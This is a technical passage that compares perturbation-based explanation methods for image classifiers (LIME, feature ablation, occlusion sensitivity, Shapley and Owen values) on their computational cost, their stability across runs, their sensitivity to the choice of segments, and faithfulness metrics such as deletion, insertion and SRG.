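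Lundberg and Lee also offer evidence that people find the equal split natural. They told 52 people a story about three men who answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together won $1 for each correct answer in the highest score, or $5, and asked them to divide the money. The Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Single removal would give the men $1, $0 and $0, because removing the first man lowers the prize to $4, while removing either of the others leaves it at $5. In this study and a similar one with 30 people, the participants' divisions agreed much better with Shapley values than with LIME or DeepLIFT.

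This supports the Shapley value as a way to share credit, but the participants already knew the rule that produced the prize, while someone explaining a CNN is usually trying to discover the rule. The Shapley values correctly show whether the dogs or the grass contribute more under all three rules.

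## How many model calls does each method need, and how repeatable is the result?

A photo with 50 segments has about 10¹⁵ possible masks, and the methods differ widely in how many they run through the model. LIME and Shapley value sampling choose their masks at random, so a second run can give different scores.

### Counting the calls

Feature ablation runs the model once on the full image and once for each segment, on a copy with that segment masked. This takes n + 1 calls for n segments, or 51 for a 224 × 224 image with 50 segments.

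The number of calls occlusion sensitivity needs depends on the patch size and the stride. On a 224 × 224 image, a patch 32 pixels wide with a stride of 8 has (224 − 32) / 8 + 1 = 25 positions along each side. That takes 625 calls, plus one for the full image. Halving the stride to 4 gives 49 positions along each side and 2,401 in total, almost four times as many.

With LIME, the user sets the number of masks N, counting the full image as one. The default is 1,000 in both LIME's own software and tidymodels' R version, which divides the image into 50 superpixels by default.

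Shapley value sampling reveals 50 segments one by one in each order, so 25 orders take 25 × 50 = 1,250 model calls. Every order ends with the full image, so a program that stores this output needs only 1,227 calls.

Exact Shapley values for 50 segments require the model's output for all 2⁵⁰ sets of segments. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* gives a much higher count, n × n! calls for n segments, because Captum's exact method goes through every order of the segments instead of every set. That is 96 calls for the dog image, which has four segments and only 16 different masks, and about 10⁶⁶ calls for an image with 50 segments.

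| Method | Formula | Calls for this image |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | n + 1 | 51 |
| Occlusion sensitivity, 32-pixel patch, stride 8 | Positions + 1 | 626 |
| LIME, 1,000 masks | N | 1,000 |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | About M × n | About 1,250 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | About 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |

Doubling the number of segments roughly doubles the cost of feature ablation and Shapley value sampling, and squares the cost of exact Shapley values.

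### Batching and run time

A graphics processor (GPU) can classify several masked images at once. The R version of LIME uses batches of 10 by default, so it processes 1,000 masked images in 100 batches. The number of model calls stays the same because the classifier still processes 1,000 images. Larger batches usually save time but need more memory. They don't reduce the cost for a user who pays an online service for each image.

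On a GPU that classifies 1,000 images per second, feature ablation takes about 0.05 seconds, occlusion 0.6 seconds, LIME 1 second and Shapley value sampling 1.25 seconds. Computing exact Shapley values would take about 36,000 years.

Running time depends on the classifier and the hardware. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* (2018), Chen, Song and colleagues reported that a budget of under 1,000 calls took less than a second on a Tesla K80 GPU, but their classifiers processed text. Lindl and colleagues' times are more relevant here because they ran LIME on photos, which took 4.4 seconds with a plain fill and about 12 seconds with the inpainter LaMa. Counting only classifier calls can greatly understate the running time with a generative fill, because it leaves out the inpainter's work.

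### A comparison at equal cost

If one method makes 51 model calls and another makes 1,250, a difference in quality may come from the number of calls. Chen and colleagues therefore gave every method the same number, four per feature. For 50 segments, that would be 200 calls, enough for 200 LIME masks or four Shapley orders.

"L-Shapley and C-Shapley: Efficient Model Interpretation for Structured Data" compares its two methods with LIME, Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values on three text classifiers. L-Shapley saves model calls by varying only the features near the one it scores, and C-Shapley by using only connected groups of features, such as unbroken runs of words. The paper tests each ranking by hiding the top words and measuring how far the log-odds of the predicted class fall, averaged over 1,000 texts.

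On film reviews, LIME and Kernel SHAP did slightly worse than L-Shapley. On news articles, L-Shapley and C-Shapley both did better than the older methods. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, C-Shapley did best by a large margin and LIME was second, while Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values did poorly. Chen and colleagues suggest that this classifier, a recurrent network, relied on long phrases. The small number of model calls probably contributed too, since after four sampled orders, the estimate for each dog in the dog image would have a standard error of 0.19, compared with a Shapley value of 0.267.

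The study is now mainly of historical interest for image classifiers. Its image tests used single pixels from small pictures, with about 4,000 model calls per image. C-Shapley beat Kernel SHAP and sampled Shapley values in these tests, but Chen and colleagues left LIME out because it works on superpixels.

### Explaining the same image twice

Feature ablation and occlusion sensitivity use no random masks, so their results can change between runs only if the segments change. This can happen because the usual quickshift software has a random seed, the number that starts its random generator. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) fixed this seed when they tested LIME, so that only the masks would differ between runs.

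With a fixed seed for the masks, LIME and Shapley value sampling also give the same scores on every run, but the scores are no more accurate because each run repeats the same sampling error. Users can see how large that error is only by changing the seed.

For the dog image with 46 extra segments that never affect the output, LIME gives each dog a score of about 0.19. With 1,000 masks and the default kernel, we estimate that this score has a standard error of about 0.013, or 7%, which is roughly twice the linear model's typical error (0.20) divided by √1,000. Shapley value sampling with 25 orders uses more calls, yet its standard error is 28% of a dog's score. LIME's relative error is smaller because every mask helps to estimate every score, while each order adds to the score of only one of the three dogs.

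A repeatable result can still be misleading. Feature ablation has no sampling error, but it ranks the grass above the dogs on every run.

Tan and colleagues found much more variation in LIME. They used it to explain a ResNet-18's predictions for 100 ImageNet photos, with ten random seeds per photo, and compared the 20 highest-scoring segments from each run. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of segments in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the index was only about 0.4, so two lists of 20 shared about 11 segments. Two random lists from an image with 50 segments would share 8 on average.

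However, this result depends on an unusual combination of settings. Tan and colleagues used straight-line distance, as the 2016 paper recommends for images, but kept the kernel width of 0.25. By their formula, a mask that hides a single segment has a weight of about 10⁻⁷, and one that hides 10 of 20 segments has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, so the full image is practically the only data point left. The regression's penalty then dominates, and tiny random differences determine the ranking.

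LIME's own software uses cosine distance by default, which gives a half-hidden image a weight of about 0.5. With that weighting, the problem Tan and colleagues described should largely disappear. Their tests support this, because LIME became more stable when they removed the weights or widened the kernel. Lindl and colleagues found high agreement between runs of ordinary LIME, which also suggests much better repeatability, though they measured it differently. A figure for LIME's instability is therefore hard to interpret without the distance measure, the kernel width and the number of masks.

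### Stabilising LIME

The simplest remedy is to use more masks, but the user doesn't know in advance how many are enough. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound on the number is far too high to be useful. *S-LIME* (Zhou, Hooker and Wang, 2021) uses a statistical test to choose the number instead.

Their version of LIME selects features one at a time with the lasso, each time adding the one most closely correlated with the part of the output that the linear model doesn't yet explain. If two features are nearly tied, new masks can reverse their order. S-LIME tests whether the leading feature would probably still lead with a new set of masks. If the test fails, it estimates how many masks are needed and starts the selection again:

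N_new = N · (Z_required / Z_observed)²

Z_observed is the leading feature's advantage relative to the random variation between runs, and Z_required is the value needed to pass the test. If 1,000 masks give a Z_observed of 0.84 and Z_required is 1.64, S-LIME increases the number of masks to about 3,800.

Zhou and colleagues tested S-LIME on a classifier that predicted sepsis from 600 features, comparing the top five features over 20 runs for 50 test cases. The average Jaccard index rose from 0.34 with LIME's 1,000 samples to 0.99 with S-LIME, which could use up to 100,000. On breast cancer data with 30 features, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.84, with S-LIME limited to 10,000 samples. S-LIME can therefore need 10 to 100 times as many model calls as LIME, and these results don't show how well it works on images.

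Zhou and colleagues set the limit because some features are equally important. The three dogs, for example, have identical correlations, so there is no true order to find and S-LIME would usually run until it reached the limit.

Bayesian versions of LIME, such as BayLIME, start from a prior, which is an assumption about the scores made before any masks are run. Each score is then roughly a compromise between the assumed value and the estimate from the masks, so it varies less from run to run. Ordinary ridge regression already amounts to a prior that every score is near zero. A prior needs no extra model calls, but the user has to choose it. If there are few masks, the scores mostly reflect the prior, even if it doesn't suit the classifier.

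GLIME, the method from Tan and colleagues, changes how the masks are drawn. The variant closest to LIME, GLIME-Binomial, drops the weights and instead shows each segment with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

where σ is the kernel width. Masks close to the full image come up more often, so they no longer need a higher weight. Tan and colleagues prove that the scores approach the same values as LIME's with the corresponding weights, and report stable results with only 200 to 400 masks.

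At σ = 0.25, the formula gives each segment about a one in nine million chance of being hidden, so 1,000 masks of an image with 50 segments would almost certainly all leave the image unchanged. Explanations from such masks would agree perfectly because no segment was ever hidden. With 1,024 masks, GLIME-Binomial's Jaccard index was 0.998 at this width but 0.772 at 0.5, 0.725 at 1 and 0.661 at 5, where many more segments are hidden. The software may not have followed the formula exactly, but the near-perfect figure is weak evidence that the explanation is useful.

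At such a narrow width, GLIME-Binomial's scores approach the single-removal scores, apart from the effect of the penalty. Feature ablation computes the single-removal scores exactly and needs fewer model calls, only 51.

Another variant, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the image instead of hiding segments. It needs no baseline and reached 0.911 at a width of 0.25 with 1,024 samples. Its scores describe how the output responds to small changes in the image, so they don't show the effect of removing an object such as a dog.

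In *OptiLIME*, Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) describe a LIME variant that avoids random samples by fitting the linear model to similar examples from the training data. This variant always gives the same answer, but they warn that it may approximate the classifier badly where few training examples are nearby. It also requires the training data, which a user with only black-box access doesn't have.

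### Explaining slightly altered images

The second kind of repeatability is whether two slightly different images get similar explanations. If adding a little noise to an image leaves the prediction almost unchanged, many users would expect the explanation to stay much the same. Feature ablation and occlusion sensitivity are not necessarily more repeatable in this sense than LIME or Shapley value sampling, because noise can change how the classifier responds to a hidden region.

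Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measured the worst case. Let e(x) be the list of scores for image x. They searched for the nearby image x′ that gives the highest value of

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

or in words, the largest change in the explanation relative to the change in the image. The search allowed 200 evaluations per image for most methods but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, because these took longer.

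In a test on 100 handwritten digits classified by a CNN, small changes to the images significantly affected every method, LIME most of all. In one example, adding random noise barely changed the probability of the predicted class but greatly changed the maps from LIME and occlusion sensitivity. Occlusion sensitivity uses no random masks, so its map must have changed because the classifier responded differently to the altered image.

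For LIME, the measure can mix variation caused by the random masks with variation caused by the change in the image. If LIME draws new masks for x′, the scores differ even when the two images are almost identical, and dividing that difference by the tiny distance between the images makes the ratio very large. Explaining the original image several times with new masks would show how much of the difference comes from the masks.

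Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola also ask whether an explanation should be stable if the classifier isn't. They think someone debugging a classifier may want to see how it responds to background noise, while someone who wants to learn about the subject of the images needs an explanation that leaves that noise out.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, tested larger and more realistic changes on about 70,000 images, using three CNNs and a vision transformer. They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it heavily as a JPEG. They compared the explanations only if the top-ranked class stayed the same, since a new prediction may rightly have a new explanation.

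They compared each pair of maps in three ways. The first was structural similarity, which compares local patterns. The others were the correlation between the rankings of all values, rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation, and the Jaccard index for the 100 highest values. The overall score is the average of the three. These are the results for ImageNet:

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation, rescaled | Top-100 overlap | Overall |
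|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

LIME also came last on the other two datasets, with 0.368 on CIFAR-10 and 0.320 on COCO, whose photos often contain several objects. The study compared LIME only with three methods that use gradients or inner layers, so it doesn't show how LIME compares with feature ablation, occlusion sensitivity or Shapley value sampling.

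LIME's rescaled score of 0.582 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.16, although Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that LIME preserved the ranking comparatively well. They ran LIME through Captum with about 100 superpixels per image. If they kept Captum's default of 25 masks, much of this variation would come from using too few masks.

Some of the measurements also don't suit LIME well. With 100 superpixels, each contains about 500 pixels, or 1,500 values across the three colour channels, and all of these values are the same. The "100 highest values" are therefore an arbitrary selection from a single superpixel. The maps are also compared pixel by pixel, so if the dog turns by 15 degrees and the explanation correctly turns with it, the two maps no longer line up and the score falls. Rotation affects Grad-CAM's score less because its map starts as a coarse 7 × 7 grid, so small shifts make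 little difference.

The reported share of images that kept their class is also inconsistent. The average given for ImageNet is 63.3%, but even the highest rates listed for the five changes average only 41%. On the other two datasets, fewer than 1% of pairs kept their class after shifting, brightening or compression, so those results mainly reflect rotation and noise. A pair also counts as long as the top class stays the same, even if the probability of that class falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

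LIME's last place is therefore a reason to check how it behaves on altered copies of an image, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar warn that a perfectly stable method can still highlight irrelevant features. A method that marked the centre of every photo without running the classifier would score a perfect 1 on their test.

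## How much does the choice of segments change the explanation?

A superpixel algorithm could easily merge dogs 1 and 2 in the dog image into one segment, for example if they touch and are the same colour. Most of the scores then change, even though the photo and the classifier stay the same. The grass is left out of the table because it scores 0.10 throughout.

| Segments | Feature ablation | LIME, equal weights | Shapley value |
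|---|---|---|---|
| Each dog, all three separate | 0 | 0.20 | 0.267 |
| Dogs 1 and 2 as one segment | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Dog 3 after that merger | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| All three dogs as one segment | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

As separate segments, dogs 1 and 2 had Shapley values that added up to 0.533. Merging them lowers their total to 0.40 and raises dog 3's value by 0.133. This happens because the first dog segment to appear gets the whole 0.80, and dog 3 now comes first in half of the orders instead of a third.

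In LIME, the merged segment's score is exactly the sum of its parts' scores. With equal weights and no regularisation, this holds for any two segments i and j and any classifier. For any given set of other visible segments, the classifier outputs v₀ when neither i nor j is visible, v_i when only i is, v_j when only j is, and v_ij when both are. On average, i adds ½(v_i − v₀) + ½(v_ij − v_j), and j adds ½(v_j − v₀) + ½(v_ij − v_i). In the sum, v_i and v_j cancel and leave v_ij − v₀, which is what the merged segment adds. Merging can still change the other segments' scores. Here, Dog 3's score doubles, and the total for the dogs rises from 0.60 to 0.80.

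Feature ablation gives the merged segment containing dogs 1 and 2 a score of 0 because dog 3 is still visible. The methods agree only when all three dogs share a segment, because the model's score is then the sum of separate contributions from the dogs and the grass.

Splitting a segment can move credit in either direction. Suppose that the algorithm cuts dog 3 in half and leaves the other dogs whole.

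| Enough of dog 3 for the 0.8 | Shapley: dog 1 | Shapley: both halves of dog 3 | LIME: dog 1 | LIME: both halves of dog 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either half | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Only both halves together | 0.333 | 0.133 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Segmentation algorithms that follow colour edges tend to cut a spotted dog into more pieces than a plain one. If an image contains both dogs and the classifier can recognise the spotted dog from any one of its pieces, the spotted dog's pieces have a higher total Shapley value than the plain dog's, even though either dog alone is enough for the prediction.

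All of these scores are correct for their own segments. Separate segments for the dogs give a score for what each dog contributes, while a merged segment gives one score for what they contribute together. Two segmentations can therefore give different rankings even if neither contains an error.

### Size and number in the four methods

Suppose each tenth of the lawn adds 0.01 to the output. With every method, the lawn scores 0.10 as a single segment but only 0.01 per piece when split into ten. LIME shows the top five segments by default, so it could show the lawn as a single segment but leave out all ten pieces. *LIMEcraft* (2021), a LIME variant that lets users draw segments by hand, warns that noise in an image can produce superpixels of very different sizes and so change which areas LIME marks. Dividing each score by the segment's area makes unequal segments easier to compare, but a tiny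 segment with a negligible total effect can then rank first.

Of the four methods, feature ablation is the most affected by redundancy when segments are small. Cutting an object into ten pieces can lower the object's total score to almost nothing. Large segments avoid this but can't show which part of the object matters.

**Occlusion sensitivity** has the same problem with its patch. If a dog fills a 64 × 64-pixel square and the classifier recognises it as long as a quarter of that square is visible, a 48-pixel patch hides at most 56% of the dog, so the map is blank. A 56-pixel patch can hide 77%, and the dog gets a high score. A larger patch doesn't require more computation. At a stride of 8 on a 224 × 224 image, going from 32 to 56 pixels lowers the number of positions from 625 to 484.

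With more segments, LIME has to estimate more scores from the same number of masks. The previous section put its sampling error at about 0.013 with 1,000 masks. If 16 segments share a total score of 0.9, their average is 0.056, about four times that error. With 300 segments, the average is 0.003, well below the error, which can then easily reverse the order of two segments ranked next to each other.

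**Shapley value sampling** divides a fixed total among the segments, so doubling the number of segments halves the average score. The estimates also become noisier when segments are interchangeable, meaning that any one of them is enough. With k such segments and M sampled orders, the standard error is √((k − 1)/M) times the true score. For three dogs, each a single segment, and 25 orders, that is 28% of the true score. Splitting each dog into four interchangeable segments raises it to 66%.

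### LIME on scanned documents

Documents are a hard case for superpixels because colour edges are a poor guide to what is on a printed page. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 classes, in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026). They used LIME to explain its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused with one another.

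The study compared Quickshift and SLIC with regular grids and with boxes that text-recognition software drew around the text. It also tested a combination that kept the boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with a grid. Masked segments were black, the regression had no regularisation, and the number of masks ranged from 100 to 8,000.

In the table below, consistency is the average rank correlation between the scores from repeated runs on the same page, where 1 means identical rankings. Insertion starts with a masked page, reveals the segments from highest to lowest score, and takes the area under the output curve. Deletion starts with the full page and hides the segments in the same order. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better.

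| Segments | Consistency | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and one background segment | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
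| Text boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Text boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Text boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

These differences are very large for a setting that many studies barely mention. Telnoff and colleagues attribute them mainly to how meaningful the segments are, because text boxes match the structure of a document while superpixels break it into arbitrary fragments.

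The consistency column doesn't support that explanation well. The most consistent segmentation is the plain 4 × 4 grid, whose 16 rectangles are placed without regard to the page's contents and can cut through a line of text. Consistency also falls steadily as the background grid gets finer, even though the text boxes stay whole, and the three finest combinations are all less consistent than SLIC. You would expect this if the number of segments itself matters. Telnoff and colleagues partly accept this, since they also plot consistency against the number of segments and find that it falls. But they don't compare text boxes with a grid of equally many rectangles, which would separate the two effects.

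Text boxes did better than the plain grid on insertion and deletion, so the meaning of the segments may matter more for those metrics. Telnoff and colleagues suggest that coarse rectangles mix useful evidence with empty background. They cite a deletion score of 0.389 for the 4 × 4 grid, but their table gives 0.126, which makes the argument much weaker.

The comparison is also uneven. With text boxes alone, the rest of the page belongs to no segment and presumably stays visible in every mask, while the other segmentations black it out. Adding one background segment to the same text boxes lowered insertion from 0.764 to 0.179 and raised deletion from 0.031 to 0.359. If the curves advance by area, one segment that covers most of the page could distort both scores by itself. Either way, the text boxes' high insertion score depends heavily on how the test treats the background.

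R² is a poor guide to explanation quality here. Quickshift has a higher R² than SLIC but does much worse on consistency and insertion. R² also rises slightly from the 10 × 10 to the 30 × 10 grid, while consistency and insertion fall. Overfitting may explain the grid result, since finer grids add coefficients.

Many RVL-CDIP scans carry an identification code that reveals the class, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that these codes affect 25–50% of predictions and that standard LIME failed to reveal them. Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC segments, the code was in the top five in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71.

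Telnoff and colleagues blame coarse superpixels that merge the code with the paper around it. But a rank of 71 means that SLIC had divided that page into at least 71 segments, so its segments weren't generally large. SLIC may also have cut the code into pieces, or sampling error may have scrambled the ranking of many small scores. They selected the 15 documents because text boxes had already found the code, so the figures don't show how often SLIC finds a code that text boxes miss. Hiding only the code would test more directly whether the classifier uses it, and takes one extra model call per document. For an auditor, a list of top superpixels that omits a code, logo or watermark is still weak evidence that the classifier ignores it.

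### Tuned superpixels and whole objects

In 2019, Schallner and colleagues showed how much LIME's default segmentation could matter. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect malaria in images of blood cells, then marked the most relevant area by hand in 85 images that the network had correctly classified as infected. They used the Jaccard index to measure how closely LIME's top segment matched the marked area.

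| Segmentation | Average overlap with the marked area |
|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.523 |
| Felzenszwalb (graph-based) | 0.856 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.888 |
| SLIC | 0.964 |
| Compact-Watershed | 0.979 |

Tuning Quickshift raised the overlap by 0.365, while switching from tuned Quickshift to the best algorithm added only 0.09. A study that compares a tuned algorithm with LIME's defaults therefore mostly measures the effect of tuning. Schallner and colleagues tuned every algorithm except default Quickshift to maximise this same overlap, so the high figures partly reflect that tuning. The overlap measures agreement with a person's view of what matters, which may not be what the classifier uses. Schallner and colleagues also warn against generalising from malaria cells, because Compact-Watershed's small, even segments might work poorly for large, irregular features.

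A more ambitious remedy is to use a segmentation model to choose the segments. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaces LIME's superpixels with masks from Segment Anything. These masks can overlap, as when one outlines a car and another its door, so the method arranges them in a tree and starts with the largest objects. It drops masks smaller than 500 pixels and assigns leftover pixels to the nearest segment. Users can then have it split the highest-scoring objects into their parts and run LIME again.

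Knab and colleagues tested this on 100 images with EfficientNetB4, a CNN, using 256 masks per explanation. Segment Anything produced about 21 segments on average, and they adjusted the other segmentation algorithms to produce similar numbers. Each explanation highlighted up to three segments. The deletion check counts the images whose predicted class changed when those segments were hidden, and the preservation check counts the images whose predicted class stayed the same when only those segments were shown. Incremental deletion hides segments in order from highest to lowest score until the class changes and measures the area under the output curve, where a smaller area is better.

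| Segments in plain LIME | Deletion check | Preservation check | Incremental deletion | Area highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything, whole objects | 72 | 77 | 1.12 | 17% |
| Segment Anything, top objects split | 45 | 63 | 1.29 | 16% |
| SLIC | 39 | 74 | 0.81 | 15% |
| Quickshift | 33 | 68 | 1.57 | 12% |
| Felzenszwalb | 43 | 71 | 1.49 | 12% |
| Watershed | 44 | 79 | 0.79 | 12% |

Hiding whole objects changed the class far more often than hiding superpixels. This may be because hiding three superpixels can leave enough of an animal visible to keep the class unchanged. When Knab and colleagues split the top objects into parts (second row), the deletion figure fell from 72 to 45, close to the figures for Watershed and Felzenszwalb, although the highlighted area hardly changed. So most of the gain seems to come from keeping objects whole. However, whole objects show little advantage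 in the preservation check, and SLIC and Watershed do better on incremental deletion.

The incremental deletion figures are hard to interpret. They can exceed 1, so they evidently depend on the number of steps before the class changes. For whole objects, the figure also dropped from 1.12 to between 0.44 and 0.50 when Knab and colleagues replaced plain LIME with S-LIME, GLIME or BayLIME, though the other results barely changed. On a second CNN, ResNet-101, the deletion check was 56 for whole objects and 40 for SLIC, but incremental deletion was 0.59 for both.

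Because the numbers of segments were similar, the study is also relevant to the question that the document experiment left open. Over 16 repeated runs on EfficientNetB4, the average standard deviation of a segment's score was 0.010 with Segment Anything and 0.011 or 0.012 with the other four algorithms, so meaningful segments made almost no difference to stability. On ResNet-101, Segment Anything was slightly less stable than the others (0.021 against 0.018 or 0.019). The document experiment used rank correlation rather than standard deviation, but these results again suggest that much of LIME's instability comes from the number of segments.

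People preferred explanations that highlighted whole objects. In a study with 87 participants and 20 images, explanations based on Segment Anything got 60% of the votes for the best explanation and an average rating of 4.16 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for Felzenszwalb and 3.01 for SLIC. Clean outlines are easier to read, but the participants couldn't know whether the classifier used the whole object or only a small part of it.

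A segmentation model can also fail completely. In a photo of a hermit crab on sand, Segment Anything returned the entire image as one segment, which leaves LIME with nothing to compare. SLIC still produced usable segments.

Even with good segments, the scoring method matters. *Explain Any Concept*, a 2023 method by Sun and colleagues, computes Shapley values for Segment Anything masks. When Knab and colleagues ran it on 50 images with a ResNet, hiding the regions it highlighted changed the predicted class in 38 cases, against 27 for LIME with Segment Anything segments. However, it took 327 seconds per image, compared with 8 for LIME, and it uses the network's internal representations, so it isn't a black-box method.

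### Splitting segments as you go

All of these methods fix the segments before computing the scores, except in the optional second round of *Beyond Pixels*. With a hierarchy of segments, a method can start with large regions and split only the ones that matter. Such methods usually score the regions with the Owen value, a 1977 extension of the Shapley value to players who belong to groups.

In the version for images, a binary tree divides the whole image into two regions, each of those into two more, and so on. The score of a region T₁ comes from averaging over whether its sibling T₂ is hidden or showing, at every level of the tree. If Q is the set of regions already visible, and segment i lies in T₁, the rule is

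Ω_i(Q, T) = ½ · Ω_i(Q ∪ T₂, T₁) + ½ · Ω_i(Q, T₁)

If a region isn't split further, its score is the change in output from adding it to Q. Regions in other branches of the tree appear only as a whole, which avoids most of the 2ⁿ masks.

Suppose a tree first separates the dogs from the grass, then dogs 1 and 2 from dog 3, and finally dog 1 from dog 2. Dog 3 scores 0.40, dogs 1 and 2 score 0.20 each, and the grass scores 0.10. The last split divides the pair's 0.40 between dogs 1 and 2 and leaves dog 3's score unchanged. Splitting a region never alters the scores outside it, so the explanation stays consistent as it gets finer. However, the scores are not symmetric, because dog 3 gets twice as much as dog 1 although the classifier treats them identically. If the tree had paired dogs 2 and 3 instead, dog 1 would have scored 0.40. With a hierarchy, the explanation therefore depends on the choice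 of tree instead of the choice of segments.

The Partition Explainer in the SHAP software makes the simplest choice and keeps cutting rectangles in half along their longer side. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, build the tree from the image's colours instead. They start with single pixels and keep merging the two neighbouring regions with the lowest value of

(colour range)² × area × √perimeter

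until one region remains. The area term keeps the tree balanced. The explanation then works down from the top, with two model calls for each split, until it has used up its budget. Splitting every region down to depth d takes about 4ᵈ calls: 170 for the 16 regions at depth 4, and 682 for the 32 at depth 5. A tree that isolates the object in fewer splits therefore saves many calls.

Rashid and colleagues tested the two trees on an artificial model whose output is the fraction of the object's pixels that are visible. The colour tree did better than the rectangles at every budget they compared. Because this model is additive, the kind of redundancy seen with the dogs can't arise, so the test measures only how fast each tree finds the object's outline. On a ResNet-50 and 574 ImageNet photos, the colour tree did better on deletion, but the rectangles did slightly better on insertion. The colour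 tree also matched the objects' outlines better, as expected of a method that follows colour edges.

These tests included LIME, with one segment for every five model calls, or 200 segments at a budget of 1,000 calls. Having so few masks per segment put LIME at a disadvantage. In a study with 20 graduate students, the colour tree's maps came first in 51% of rankings and LIME's in 10%, but the pairwise difference wasn't significant at the 5% level.

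Segment Anything's masks can't be used directly in such a tree because they overlap and leave gaps. The Owen value needs regions that cover the image without overlapping and that divide into smaller regions. Rashid and colleagues explain this mismatch and leave the conversion to future work.

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, object to both rectangles and SLIC because neither keeps coarse and fine segments consistent with each other. Their method draws coarse regions with edge detection and builds finer ones by merging. They also argue that the null player axiom is wrong for images, because a pixel whose neighbours carry the same information adds nothing and so gets a score near zero. This argument describes single removal better than the Shapley value, which is 0.267 for each dog even though the other two dogs carry the same information.

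Zhou, Xiao and Weng estimate that their method's computation grows at a rate between n² and n³ for n features, instead of 2ⁿ. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so even n² is about 2.5 billion, and a user would still have to use segments much larger than single pixels.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) criticise LIME because it never refines its initial segments, so an explanation based on crude segments includes irrelevant pixels. Their tool, ReX, avoids a fixed segmentation by repeatedly refining the areas it hides. It looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to keep the predicted class. On their test images, these sets averaged 3–5% of the picture. For the dog image, ReX might return a single dog or part of one. This would show the user one area that is sufficient for the prediction, but not that two other dogs would also have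 been sufficient.

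## How is faithfulness measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Feature ablation ranks the grass first in the dog image, while Shapley values rank the dogs first. We can judge these rankings because we know the rule that produces the output. For a real CNN nobody knows the true scores, so researchers test an explanation indirectly, by hiding or revealing the segments it marks as important and checking whether the output changes as the scores imply.

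### Deletion, insertion and SRG

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the two most common tests, deletion and insertion, along with an explanation method that uses random masks. Deletion hides the segments from the highest score down, and insertion reveals them in the same order. As in the study of scanned documents, a good explanation gives a small area under the output curve for deletion and a large one for insertion.

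For the dog image, we can take the area as the average of five outputs, after changing 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 segments.

| Test and ranking | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, grass first (ablation) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.66 |
| Deletion, dogs first (Shapley) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Insertion, grass first (ablation) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.56 |
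| Insertion, dogs first (Shapley) | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.66 |

The Shapley ranking wins both tests. The symmetric relevance gain (SRG), which Blücher and colleagues proposed, is the insertion area minus the deletion area. It is −0.10 for the ablation ranking and +0.10 for the Shapley ranking. (One equation in their paper swaps which direction is better for the two areas, but their diagram agrees with the definitions here.)

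A random ranking averages 0.65 on both tests, so its SRG is zero. The Shapley ranking beats chance by 0.09 on deletion but by only 0.01 on insertion. The best order for insertion is dog, grass, dog, dog, with an area of 0.70, because once one dog is visible, only the grass still adds anything. But this order ranks the grass above two of the three identical dogs, and its deletion area of 0.68 is worse than chance.

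If insertion and deletion use the same fill, revealing the most important segments first produces the same images as hiding the least important first, in reverse order. Petsiuk and colleagues instead hid segments with a constant colour for deletion and started insertion from a blurred image, because shapes revealed on a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, an oval region may look like a balloon. With two fills, the difference between the areas is no longer zero for a random ranking. It is likely to be positive, because a blurred photo still contains evidence for the class.

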